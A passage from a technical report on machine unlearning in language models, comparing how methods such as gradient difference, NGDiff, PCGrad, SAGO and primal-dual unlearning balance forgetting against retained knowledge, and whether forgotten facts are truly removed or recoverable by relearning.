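When λ is very large, the ascent hardly matters and the method fits the sample of retained data, with an error of about √(p/n). With p = 100 parameters, a million retained examples, a sample of n = 10,000, ω = 0.1 and δ = 1, the best possible error is about 0.02, ignoring constants, while fitting the sample alone gives about 0.1. No λ closes this gap, because the minimum of the gradient difference objective doesn't depend on the original model, which contains information from the full million examples.

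Xie and colleagues propose minimizing −ω·L_f plus a penalty for moving away from the original parameters, weighted by the curvature of the original training loss. For squared errors, this penalty is a close substitute for the original loss, so subtracting ω·L_f removes only the forgotten data's contribution. In the example, the objective is (θ − 1.9)² − 0.1(θ − 1)², which has its minimum at exactly 2.

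The theorem describes the minimum of the objective, which a short run on a language model never reaches. Such a run starts from the original model and stays fairly close to it, so stopping early provides some of the same anchoring. This may be why λ values around 1 or 2 can give usable results in practice, although the linear example requires a much higher weight.

### How a cap changes the role of the weight

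With a cap c on the forget loss, λ does limit the total damage to the retain loss. The capped forget term lies between 0 and c, so it can lower the objective by at most c over the whole run. If the objective is lower at the end of training than at the start, then

rise in L_r ≤ c/λ

With c = 3.9 and λ = 1, the retain loss could still rise by as much as 3.9, which would multiply perplexity by about 49. With λ = 10, it could rise by at most 0.39, which would raise perplexity by about half. Without a cap on the forget loss, no such limit exists for any λ. The guarantee covers only the average loss on the retain set used in training, not other knowledge.

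The weight λ also matters less late in the run. Once the loss on every forget-set token is above the cap, only the retain loss has a gradient. λ then only scales that gradient, and Adam largely cancels the scaling. Before that point, λ determines whether the model reaches the cap and how much it is damaged on the way. If the same text is in both the forget and retain sets, λ still determines whether the model forgets it.

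A cap should therefore make it less risky to set λ too low. It can't help when λ is too high, as in the SUITE run with λ = 5, where the model probably needed more ascent on most of the facts. These predictions come from the mathematics, since no published sweep seems to vary λ with and without a cap.

A single weight also applies equally to every forgotten token, although forgetting a name reduces general ability far less than forgetting the word "in". *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) uses this difference to define which tokens to forget. A token is specific to the forget set if the model can minimize the token's forget loss while keeping the retain loss at or very near its minimum, which should be impossible for ordinary grammatical words.

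Training can provably find the specific tokens if they are separated clearly enough from the others. The developer fixes the number of tokens to forget, at no more than the true number of specific ones, and minimizes the combined loss over both the parameters and the choice of tokens. The best solution then selects only specific tokens. The proof requires a forget loss with a lower bound. Plain ascent has no such bound, so driving any single token's loss high enough could offset any damage to the retain set. A capped loss meets the requirement because its lowest value is −c.

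### Gradient difference as an untuned baseline

Many papers use gradient difference as a baseline for a new method, and the SUITE results show how much the settings can affect the comparison. The best NPO run on the Llama model revealed 12% of the facts and scored 39.8 on retained questions. Gradient difference with λ = 2 beat it on both measures, with 4% and 45.2. With λ = 0.5, gradient difference revealed 68% and would have seemed to fail at forgetting. JensUn++, with 0% and 50.5, was ahead of every gradient difference run, so its advantage doesn't depend on a poorly tuned baseline.

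A shared learning rate can be just as unfair. Peleg and colleagues settled on a learning rate for NPO that was 16 times the one for gradient difference. Gradient difference would probably have done severe damage at NPO's rate, and NPO would probably have caused very little forgetting at the lower rate.

The MOX results on the MUSE news articles reflect uneven tuning. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* reports results for MOX at five extrapolation strengths and for two further variants, but only one result for gradient difference. That result's figures match those in the original MUSE paper to the decimal, so the researchers apparently reused them. MOX scored about twice as high as gradient difference on retained knowledge, but that lead might shrink if λ and the learning rate were also tuned for gradient difference.

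Settings tuned carefully on one task may not work as well on another. Peleg and colleagues chose their settings on the Challenger topic, where the Llama model revealed 4% of the facts after gradient difference. With the same settings, it revealed 38% on average after unlearning all four topics in turn. Unlearning later topics could have brought back some of the earlier facts, so the weight may not explain the whole increase.

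## Methods that set the weight during training

A fixed retain weight λ can't adjust as the forget and retain gradients change during training, so several methods recompute the balance between forgetting and retaining at every step, using the lengths of the two gradients, the angle between them, or the retain loss.

A changing weight doesn't necessarily limit the forget loss. In the earlier classifier with two parameters, the retained example depends only on a and the forgotten example only on b, so no fixed λ limits the forget loss. A changing λ can't limit it either, unless the ascent steps also shrink fast enough.

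### Normalizing the gradients

Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, propose normalized gradient difference (NGDiff). It divides each gradient by its own length before subtracting:

g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖

Apart from the step size, this is gradient difference with λ = ‖g_f‖/‖g_r‖. If the forget gradient becomes 50 times as long as the retain gradient, λ rises to 50, and it falls again when that ratio falls.

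A small enough step along this direction always lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the two gradients point in the same direction. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, a step of size η changes the retain loss by about −η‖g_r‖(1 − c) and the forget loss by about +η‖g_f‖(1 − c). Both changes are tiny when the gradients point in nearly the same direction. For the earlier example, (2, 1) and (2.1, 0.9), a step size of 0.1 lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss by 0.0004 each, whereas plain gradient difference raised both losses.

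Normalizing the gradient to length 1 makes the ascent stronger at the start and somewhat weaker at the end. In the Mira Voss example, the first normalized step lowers Oslo's probability from 0.844 to 0.600, while the first step of plain ascent lowers it only to 0.808. Once the model has nearly stopped predicting Oslo, the loss rises by about 1.4 per step with normalization instead of nearly 2, but it still has no upper bound.

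Bu and colleagues also set the learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, they measure the retain loss at three points: the current parameters, one step ahead and one step back. They fit a parabola to the three values and use the step size at its lowest point. Because this calculation doesn't include the forget loss, it doesn't stop the ascent in the two-parameter classifier. With a = 5, the exact version of the rule gives a step size of about 1, so b falls by about 1 at every step until training ends.

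The next table shows ROUGE scores on TOFU's 20-author task, with the forgotten authors first and the retained authors second. All the models started at about 1 on both.

| Model | λ = 9 | λ = 1 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
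| Mistral 7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

The fixed weights gave very different results on different models, while NGDiff made every model forget. NGDiff also retained much more knowledge on most models, but not on Falcon-1B, where λ = 9 did about as well. The gap between λ = 1 and λ = 9 is wide, so a value in between might have done better on Phi-1.5 or Llama. Bu and colleagues also tried λ of about 2.3 on Phi-1.5, and the model forgot the authors but kept less of the knowledge it was meant to retain than it did with NGDiff.

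Most of NGDiff's benefit on Phi-1.5 came from normalization rather than the automatic learning rate. With a hand-tuned rate, NGDiff scored 0.61 on the retained authors, compared with 0.31 for λ = 1 at a similar level of forgetting. The automatic rate raised NGDiff's score to 0.75 but lowered the λ = 1 score to 0.03.

On the MUSE news articles, the Llama model scored higher on the knowledge it was meant to keep with NGDiff than with λ = 1 (0.56 against 0.28, down from 0.65 before unlearning). But it also scored higher on the articles it was meant to forget (0.46 against 0.29, down from 0.76), so some of the benefit may come from milder unlearning.

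Bu and colleagues prove that if training converges, the result is Pareto optimal, which means that no other model does better on one of the two losses without doing worse on the other. This guarantee is weak because, as they point out, a model that has memorized both sets perfectly is also Pareto optimal. With an unbounded forget loss, training may never converge.

They also test loss normalization, which divides each gradient by the corresponding loss. If the gradient before division stays the same size, the ascent is a tenth as strong at a forget loss of 10 as at a loss of 1, and the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. This is slower than without normalization, but the loss still has no upper limit.

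### Keeping the ascent at a tenth of the descent

Alberti and colleagues' method for image generators keeps the forget gradient at about 10% of the retain gradient, which corresponds to λ = 10·‖g_f‖/‖g_r‖. They start by writing the loss on the retained images as the loss on all the images minus the forgotten image's share. When the forgotten image is one face out of 30,000, that share is far too small to cause forgetting, so they increase its weight until the forget gradient reaches 10% of the retain gradient.

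Their results on celebrity faces suggest that the ascent itself did little harm to image quality. Fine-tuning only on the other faces gave a Fréchet inception distance of 19.6, barely better than the 20.1 with the limited ascent. But the generator fine-tuned this way still reproduced the face it was meant to forget. With the limited ascent, the face's negative log-likelihood rose from 1.26 to 1.59, compared with 6.84 after ascent alone.

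The rule slows the ascent whenever the retain gradient shrinks. In the two-parameter classifier, a rises more and more slowly because the retained example is already correct, and b falls only a tenth as much. To raise the forget loss by 10, a would have to rise by about 100, which would take an astronomical number of steps. The forget loss would therefore hardly move, even though it has no formal limit. Real training uses random batches, whose retain gradients don't fade to zero, so the ascent can continue.

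A 10% limit can also prevent forgetting altogether. To first order, the forget loss rises only if the cosine similarity between the two gradients is below 0.1. Above 0.1, the retain gradient lowers the forget loss more than the ascent raises it. The similarity may be low enough when the model has to forget a single face among thousands, but it often won't be for a language model's forget and retain texts.

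### Removing the conflict between the gradients

In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) treat retention as the main task and allow forgetting only where it does not oppose retention. They test two rules, written here with this report's sign convention.

**PCGrad** was originally a method for training one model on several tasks. When g_f · g_r is positive, so that ascent would raise the retain loss, PCGrad removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient:

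g_f′ = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

The update uses λ·g_r − g_f′. Because g_f′ is perpendicular to g_r, the ascent has no first-order effect on the retain loss.

**SAGO** chooses between the forget and retain gradients separately for each parameter. It uses only the forget gradient if ascent on the forget loss and descent on the retain loss would move the parameter in the same direction, and only the retain gradient if they would move it in opposite directions. As a result, no parameter moves opposite to the direction of descent on the retain loss.

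Suppose g_r = (1, 2), g_f = (−4, 5), the step size is 0.1, and λ = 1 where the method uses a fixed weight. The two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.42.

| Rule | Change in parameters | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | (−0.50, 0.30) | +0.10 | +3.50 |
| NGDiff | (−0.11, −0.01) | −0.13 | +0.37 |
| Forget gradient at 10% | (−0.11, −0.18) | −0.48 | −0.46 |
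| PCGrad | (−0.62, 0.06) | −0.50 | +2.78 |
| SAGO | (−0.40, −0.20) | −0.80 | +0.60 |

All four adaptive rules lower the retain loss, but the 10% rule also lowers the forget loss. This example is plausible because Xiao and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between the two gradients during gradient difference on WMDP's cybersecurity material.

In the table, PCGrad takes the same step as gradient difference with λ = 2.2. Whenever the gradients conflict, PCGrad adds g_f · g_r/‖g_r‖² to λ. Xiao and colleagues apply the formula separately to each module of the network, which in effect gives each module its own λ. SAGO can't be written as a single weight.

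The table assumes plain gradient steps. On Adam's first step, where only the sign of each gradient entry matters, PCGrad would change the parameters by (−0.1, 0.1) and raise the retain loss by 0.1, which the projection is meant to prevent. With SAGO, the retain loss would still fall because every gradient entry has the same sign as the matching entry of the retain gradient, although in this example the forget loss would also fall slightly. Momentum from earlier steps can also weaken SAGO's protection.

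Xiao and colleagues tested both rules on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using WMDP's biology material as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table shows MMLU accuracy, a measure of general knowledge, with accuracy on the hazardous questions in brackets.

| Forget loss | Plain sum | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 26.7 (26.1) | 56.4 (28.7) | 57.4 (28.2) |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 (24.7) | 53.0 (24.5) | 54.1 (26.0) |

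The original model scored 59.8 on MMLU and 64.4 on the hazardous questions. SimNPO, whose gradient fades as the model forgets, had the largest recovery, to 57.4. But both rules also worked well with plain gradient ascent, where the ordinary sum had reduced the model to guessing.

The researchers conclude that the direction of the gradients matters more than the balance between the losses, but their comparison only partly supports this. With plain ascent, PCGrad applied to the whole network reached an MMLU score of 51.0, compared with 53.0 for the version that treats modules separately. The whole-network version only changes λ from step to step, so a better balance could account for most of the recovery from the baseline's 25.1. A higher fixed λ might also have prevented the baseline's collapse. On the cybersecurity material, where gradient difference had not collapsed, SAGO raised MMLU only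 from 55.6 to 59.7.

Forgetting real people was harder. The task, on the RWKU benchmark, was to forget 50 famous people while keeping knowledge about related people. Adding SAGO to plain ascent raised the score on the related people from 15.5 to 32.1, and SAGO with SimNPO reached 56.9. The original model had scored 85.1, so avoiding conflict with the retain batch evidently doesn't protect all related knowledge.

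Xiao and colleagues argue that, with equal weights, SAGO's update is always more closely aligned with the retain gradient than PCGrad's, but there are counterexamples. When g_r = (1, 1) and g_f = (−10, −0.1), the two tasks don't conflict, and the cosine similarity with the retain gradient is 0.71 for SAGO and 0.77 for PCGrad. Xiao and colleagues still measured better alignment for SAGO on average, at 0.57 against 0.52.

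Both rules can protect the retained data from the ascent on the forget loss, but neither bounds that loss or stops the ascent. In the two-parameter classifier, the gradients never conflict, so neither rule weakens the ascent on b.

### Treating retention as a constraint

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, ask the developer to choose an acceptable retain loss instead of a weight. Their method, primal-dual unlearning (PDU), minimizes a forget loss subject to L_r ≤ ε, where ε is slightly above the original model's retain loss. After an initial period with a fixed λ, it updates the weight at every step:

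λ_new = max(0, λ + s·(L_r − ε))

Here s is the step size for the weight λ. Suppose ε = 0.3, s = 1 and λ = 1. If the retain loss is 0.5, λ rises by 0.2 per step and reaches 2 after five steps. If the retain loss is 0.1, λ falls by 0.2 per step and reaches zero after five steps. The retain loss then has no effect on training until it exceeds 0.3 again. This avoids optimizing a retain loss that is already good enough.

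The constraint limits damage to the retain set if the weight adjusts quickly enough, but it doesn't limit forgetting. In the two-parameter classifier, the retain loss stays below the limit no matter how far b falls, so with plain ascent, λ would drop to zero while the forget loss kept rising.

Entesari and colleagues avoid this by replacing cross-entropy with a forget loss that has a floor. At each position, they square the difference between the largest logit and the average logit. For the Mira Voss logits of 4, 2 and 1, this gives (4 − 2.33)², or 2.78. The loss reaches its minimum, zero, only when all the logits are equal, which means the model is guessing uniformly. PDU's objective is bounded because of this loss, not because of the changing weight.

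PDU's target is still far beyond the forgetting a retrained model would show on TOFU. On the 20-author task, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.680 for utility and 0.914 for forgetting after PDU, where a higher forgetting score means more forgetting. The retrained reference scored 0.645 and 0.694, and gradient difference with λ = 1 scored 0.529 and 0.583. But on the MUSE news articles, with a 13-billion-parameter model, gradient difference scored higher than PDU on retained knowledge (0.488 against 0.452) at almost the same level of forgetting.

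PDU still needs tuning. When Peleg and colleagues tested it on SUITE's Challenger topic, the share of facts the model revealed ranged from 100% to 16% depending on the learning rate. At the rate they chose, the model revealed 36% and scored 46.8 on retained questions, compared with 4% and 45.2 for tuned gradient difference. But after the same model had unlearned all four topics in turn, PDU beat gradient difference on both measures.

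### Adaptive weighting in JensUn++

JensUn++, the refusal-based method of Peleg and colleagues, multiplies its forget loss by

‖g_r‖ / (‖g_f‖ + 0.00001)

where both gradients are with respect to the logits. Computing them there adds almost no work, because the training code doesn't need another pass back through the network. If the retain gradient has length 0.02 and the forget gradient 0.5, the factor is about 0.04, which makes the two equal in length. The method then applies fixed weights, 0.33 for forgetting and 1 for retention in the main Llama experiment, so the forget gradient ends up a third as long as the retain gradient.

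The retain gradient is zero at the start, so the factor would cancel all forgetting at that point. JensUn++ therefore applies the factor only when both losses exceed 0.00001.

Without this balancing, the model failed to forget the Challenger facts at the usual learning rate, which suggests that the factor strengthened the forget term over much of the run. With a learning rate 13 times as high and a larger forget weight, the unbalanced version revealed none of the facts and scored 49.8 on retained questions, close to the full method's 50.5. After brief further training on retained questions, the unbalanced version revealed 44% of the facts and the full method 16%, though the changes in learning rate and forget weight may explain part of this gap.

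The balancing factor doesn't bound the forget loss, but this isn't a problem in JensUn++, because its Jensen–Shannon loss is already bounded above and below. Rescaling can counteract a safeguard in the forget loss. When the gradient of a saturating loss shrinks, normalization scales it back up. With truncation, normalization would likewise restore the ascent step to its full size and concentrate it on the few tokens still below the cap. A developer who wanted to use both truncation and normalization could calculate the scale from the uncapped loss and then apply the cap.

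### Reweighting tokens and examples

Other methods change the weights within the forget set. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares weights such as p^β, which shrink as the model forgets a token, with weights such as (1 − p)^β, which favour unlikely and often more informative tokens. In its experiments, weighting individual tokens usually works better than weighting whole examples. Only the shrinking weights slow the ascent, and if training treats p^β as a constant at each step, the cross-entropy ℓ can still rise slowly without limit. Yüce and colleagues include the weight in the loss itself, as p^β · ln p. This equals −ℓ·exp(−βℓ) and is lowest at ℓ = 1/β, so β = 0.25 acts like a soft cap at a loss of 4. In their test on TOFU, where both methods had correct labels for which tokens to forget, plain ascent scored 39.5 and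 the bounded loss scored 86.2 on a scale that subtracts damage to retained knowledge from forgetting.

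## Whether the knowledge is removed or hidden

A high forget loss shows that a model no longer gives the forgotten answers in the form used in training. The information may still be in the weights, and new wording or a little more training could recover it. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of unlearning and place most gradient-based methods on the lowest, which they call behavioural suppression. Whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train those further.

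### What removal would mean

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal with the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine that it had been 1949, that the training text had reflected this, and that the developer had then unlearned the fact in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights in the two cases should not differ in any predictable way. Formally,

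I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning procedure. I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With two equally likely answers, it lies between 0 and 1 bit. If someone with the weights could always work out the year, it would be 1 bit, and if they were right 75% of the time, it would be at least 0.19 bits. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

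Unlimited ascent can fail this definition even when the model never gives the right answer. Suppose it lowers the probability of "1948" to one in a billion and leaves "1949" at 10%. If the true year had been 1949, the two probabilities would be swapped. Anyone who knows how the developer unlearned the fact can identify the true year by its abnormally low probability, so the weights still contain the full bit. A cap that stops the ascent when the two years are about equally likely would avoid leaving this clue, although other parts of the network could still hold the answer.

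*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to distinguish the information in a model's outputs from the information in its hidden activations. If the final layers don't use a fact, the outputs can reveal almost nothing about it even though the earlier layers still encode it. Ascent usually changes the earlier layers too, so experiments are needed to determine how much of the knowledge it removes.

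### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test that uses the forget set itself also teaches the model the answers, which makes it hard to tell recovery from new learning. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V. The facts are independent, so knowing those in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V. The test then has three steps:

1. Unlearn all the facts in both groups.
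2. Retrain the model on the facts in T.
3. Ask about the facts in V.

Any knowledge of V that returns must have been in the weights all along. Deeb and Roger used 785 multiple-choice questions from each dataset, with four fifths in T and one fifth in V. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5%. Their measure was

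recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

with both models retrained on T first. For knowledge from pretraining, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, the rate was at least 88% for every method. The knowledge also returned when they allowed much larger losses of retained ability, and often when they left out the retain term altogether. The need to protect other knowledge was therefore not what had kept the facts in the weights.

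The recovery rate counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would still mean that about 79% of the original model's above-chance accuracy had come back.

The result was different for facts learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays for invented people and then unlearned them. Recovery was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so gradient difference may have left very little of the knowledge in the model. An earlier version of the paper reported recovery here too, but some names in the dataset appeared twice with different birthdays, and most of the recovery disappeared once Deeb and Roger fixed this.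 They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from pretraining.

In another experiment, they made sure the facts stayed in the weights by teaching the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, then freezing those layers and applying gradient difference to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. Gradient difference can evidently hide knowledge that is fully intact, and retraining can expose this.

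A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because retraining on T might not uncover V if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that full removal is more than safety strictly requires, since making knowledge very hard to reach may be enough, but they point out that developers tend to overestimate how hard the knowledge is to reach.

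### Matching the reference is not enough

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model's outputs suggest that unlearning has worked perfectly. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs on both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the unlearned model learned it much faster than the reference model did.

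The old weights were responsible, because a third model that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The same pattern appeared in models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. So even a cap that matched the retrained reference's loss on every token would not guarantee removal.

An unlearned model can also match a retrained reference only on the wording used in training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models that seemed to match on that wording. On reworded versions of the forgotten facts, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than that of a model that never learned them, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability. This test rejected 77% to 87% of the models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or another loss-based method. Methods that edit the weights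 directly forgot the facts across wordings but did more damage to retained knowledge.

Erased knowledge sometimes returns without any relevant training. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied small networks trained on logical clauses and found that training on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased one. Erasing with gradient ascent gave similar results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) notes that quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, can also restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. It therefore recommends examining changes inside the model as well as its answers.

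### Relearning speed as a measure

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO rapidly recovered TOFU answers. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but fell short of retraining.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* turns the speed of relearning into a single number. At each step of relearning, it measures how far the forget loss is above the lowest value it can reach, and adds up these differences. For a convex loss and suitable step sizes, the total is at most

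κ · (starting loss − lowest loss)

where κ is the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. Ascent raises the starting loss, but this only raises the upper limit on the total. If the loss is quadratic and curves equally in every direction, gradient descent with the theorem's step size reaches the minimum in one step, however high it started.

The total can also be large simply because the loss starts high. Suppose one model starts 100 above the minimum loss and recovers in a single step, while another starts 2 above it and recovers evenly over 40 steps. The totals are 100 and about 41, so the first model seems to have forgotten more, although it relearns far faster. The number of steps a model needs to reach a fixed loss would be a safer measure.

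### Why fourteen methods stop early

Yin and colleagues suggest why forgotten answers return so easily. They compared 14 methods on TOFU's 20-author task using the margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct token and the most likely wrong one. They measured it only at the position where the model was most uncertain, because most tokens in an answer are easy to predict even for the retrained reference.

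| Average margin | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| Gradient difference | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| JensUn | −0.56 | −0.10 | +0.28 |

In the smallest reference model, the leading wrong token was typically about 55 times as likely as the correct one. After gradient difference, it was only about 10 times as likely. This shortfall, which Yin and colleagues call the "margin cliff", appeared in 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size.

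Saturating losses such as NPO and JensUn push less as a token becomes less likely, so the retain loss can balance them before forgetting is complete. Suppose the forget loss pushes a token's probability p down with strength p, while shared wording in the retained text pulls it up with a constant strength of 0.05. The probability then settles at 0.05. If the retrained reference would give the token 0.01, forgetting has stopped too soon, and longer training won't lower the probability further.

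Ascent pushes with strength 1 − p. In this example, once p falls below 0.95, the ascent stays stronger than the pull, so training has no natural stopping point unless the retain loss pulls harder. Yin and colleagues therefore have to assume that the retain loss limits the forgetting in gradient difference.

The leading wrong token can have a probability of at most 1 − p, so the margin is always at least ln(p/(1 − p)). When the researchers measured this quantity in the trained models, it confirmed the shortfall without the assumption in 34 of the 42 cases. The theorem therefore describes the trained models well, but it doesn't explain why the ones trained with gradient difference stopped where they did.

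The one exception was gradient difference on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the margin ended 0.5 below the reference's. The model's written answers about real authors and world facts had collapsed to ROUGE scores of 0.09 or less. Its MMLU accuracy was still 65.9%, compared with 67.0% before unlearning, so it could often recognize a right answer that it could no longer write. The damage didn't make the forgetting unusually durable. After brief retraining on 20 of the forgotten questions, the model scored 0.28 on the others, slightly more than the NPO model's 0.25.

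On the 1-billion-parameter model, the average ROUGE score after this retraining was 0.41 across the 14 methods, and 0.43 for gradient difference. The model trained with gradient difference had first answered "Chen Wei" when asked for the name of an invented author born in Taipei. After retraining on other questions, it gave the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. But ROUGE also counts shared wording, so a score of 0.41 doesn't mean that 41% of the facts came back. In the BLADE experiments, a retrained reference model of the same size scored 0.38 on a smaller TOFU task without any relearning.

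### Margin Calibration and its cost

Yin and colleagues propose Margin Calibration, a short round of extra training for a model that has already been through unlearning. For each answer token, it adds the loss

(1/κ) · ln(1 + exp(κ(m − m_ref)))

where m is the model's margin, m_ref is the retrained reference's margin on the same token, and κ is 5. This κ is a setting that controls how sharply the push switches off. If the margin is 1 above the reference's, the push has 99% of its full strength. It has 50% when the two are equal, and less than 1% when the margin is 1 below. A KL penalty on unrelated instructions protects the model's general behaviour, and the original unlearning loss continues to run.

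Averaged over the 14 methods on the smallest model, the ROUGE score after relearning fell from 0.41 to 0.18. TOFU utility fell from 0.44 to 0.11, but those two figures come from different evaluation programs. Under the same program, utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11, which is still a severe loss. The next table shows the results for gradient difference.

| Gradient difference, 1 billion parameters | Before | After calibration |
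|---|---|---|
| Margin compared with the reference's | +1.7 | −91 |
| ROUGE after relearning | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 46.9 | 38.1 |
| AUC of a loss-based membership inference attack | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The calibrated model's margin fell far below the reference's. The new loss almost stops pushing the margin down once it is below the reference's, but it doesn't pull it back up, and the ascent from gradient difference never stops. Continued ascent can't be the whole cause, because JensUn, which has a bounded loss, also ended 73 below the reference.

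The overshoot also made the forgotten text easier to detect. An attacker who reversed every guess would turn the AUC of 0.07 into 0.93, which is higher than the 0.88 before calibration. The calibrated model produced only repeated question marks when prompted about the author from Taipei. After relearning, its output was fluent again but stated that the author's full name was not provided.

Larger models lost less general knowledge. With 8 billion parameters, gradient difference lowered MMLU accuracy only from 65.9% to 65.3%, although a few other methods lowered it much more. A version of Margin Calibration that doesn't need a retrained reference gave an average ROUGE score of 0.20 after relearning, but reduced average utility further, to 0.07.

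Yin and colleagues tried stopping the calibration of gradient difference earlier, when the margin was 2, 5 or 10 below the reference's, but utility was zero each time. A stronger KL penalty worked better, raising utility from 0.11 to 0.22 and lowering the ROUGE score after relearning from 0.16 to 0.05. They conclude that the damage came more from pressure on the wrong tokens than from too much training.

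### Whether a cap stops too early

These results suggest that truncation has a drawback. The cap protects the model by stopping the ascent, but the loss then no longer trains the model to forget. Capped cross-entropy meets Yin and colleagues' definition of a saturating loss because its gradient is zero once the correct token is unlikely enough. Unlike NPO, it keeps a strong gradient until the token's loss reaches the cap, which the developer sets.

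The inequality from their proof shows how high the cap has to be. When a token's loss is exactly c, its margin is at least

−ln(e^c − 1)

| Cap c | Lowest possible margin at the cap |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.85 |
| 3 | −2.95 |
| 4 | −3.98 |
| 5 | −4.99 |

A cap of 2 would roughly match the retrained reference's average loss per token on TOFU, but it would be too low for the most uncertain tokens, where the reference's margin is about −4. The ascent on those tokens would stop well short of the reference, unless a large step overshot the cap. A cap somewhat above 4 would let the ascent reach the reference on those tokens, but it would also allow far too much forgetting on easier ones.

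There is some evidence that more gradient ascent makes forgetting last longer. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* tested gradient ascent on TOFU by retraining the model on text that left out certain book titles. After brief ascent, the model recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time, and recovery became harder the further the ascent had gone. When Yin and colleagues switched off the ascent term of gradient difference during calibration, the ROUGE score after relearning was 0.30 instead of 0.16, so the unlimited ascent had contributed to the resistance to relearning.

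A broken model can also look resistant to relearning. In one test, gradient ascent alone gave a ROUGE score of only 0.04 after relearning, but the model's utility was zero. A model that can no longer answer any question will also fail on the forgotten ones, so a low score after relearning is little evidence that the knowledge was removed unless the model has kept its other abilities.

The main objection to more pressure to forget is that it mostly teaches the model to avoid an answer. The reversed membership attack can detect this avoidance. The avoidance is also often reversible, since Deeb and Roger recovered knowledge learned in pretraining even after unlearning without a retain term.

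Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain why it reverses so easily. They looked for the directions in which a model's internal activations vary most across the forget set. A few such directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these shared directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified linear model, the share that relearning reverses is about

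1 − exp(−aσ²t)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, t is the number of relearning steps and a is a constant. If relearning reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. More ascent along the shared directions would therefore add mostly changes that are easy to undo.

Their remedy is to keep unlearning out of the shared directions. They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using Deeb and Roger's split of the facts. The unlearning loss in the table pushes the feedforward layers' outputs until they are perpendicular to the original outputs, and then its gradient becomes zero.

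| | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 (no unlearning) | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Perpendicular outputs | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| The same, with shared directions removed from the gradient | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| The same, with them also removed from the loss | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

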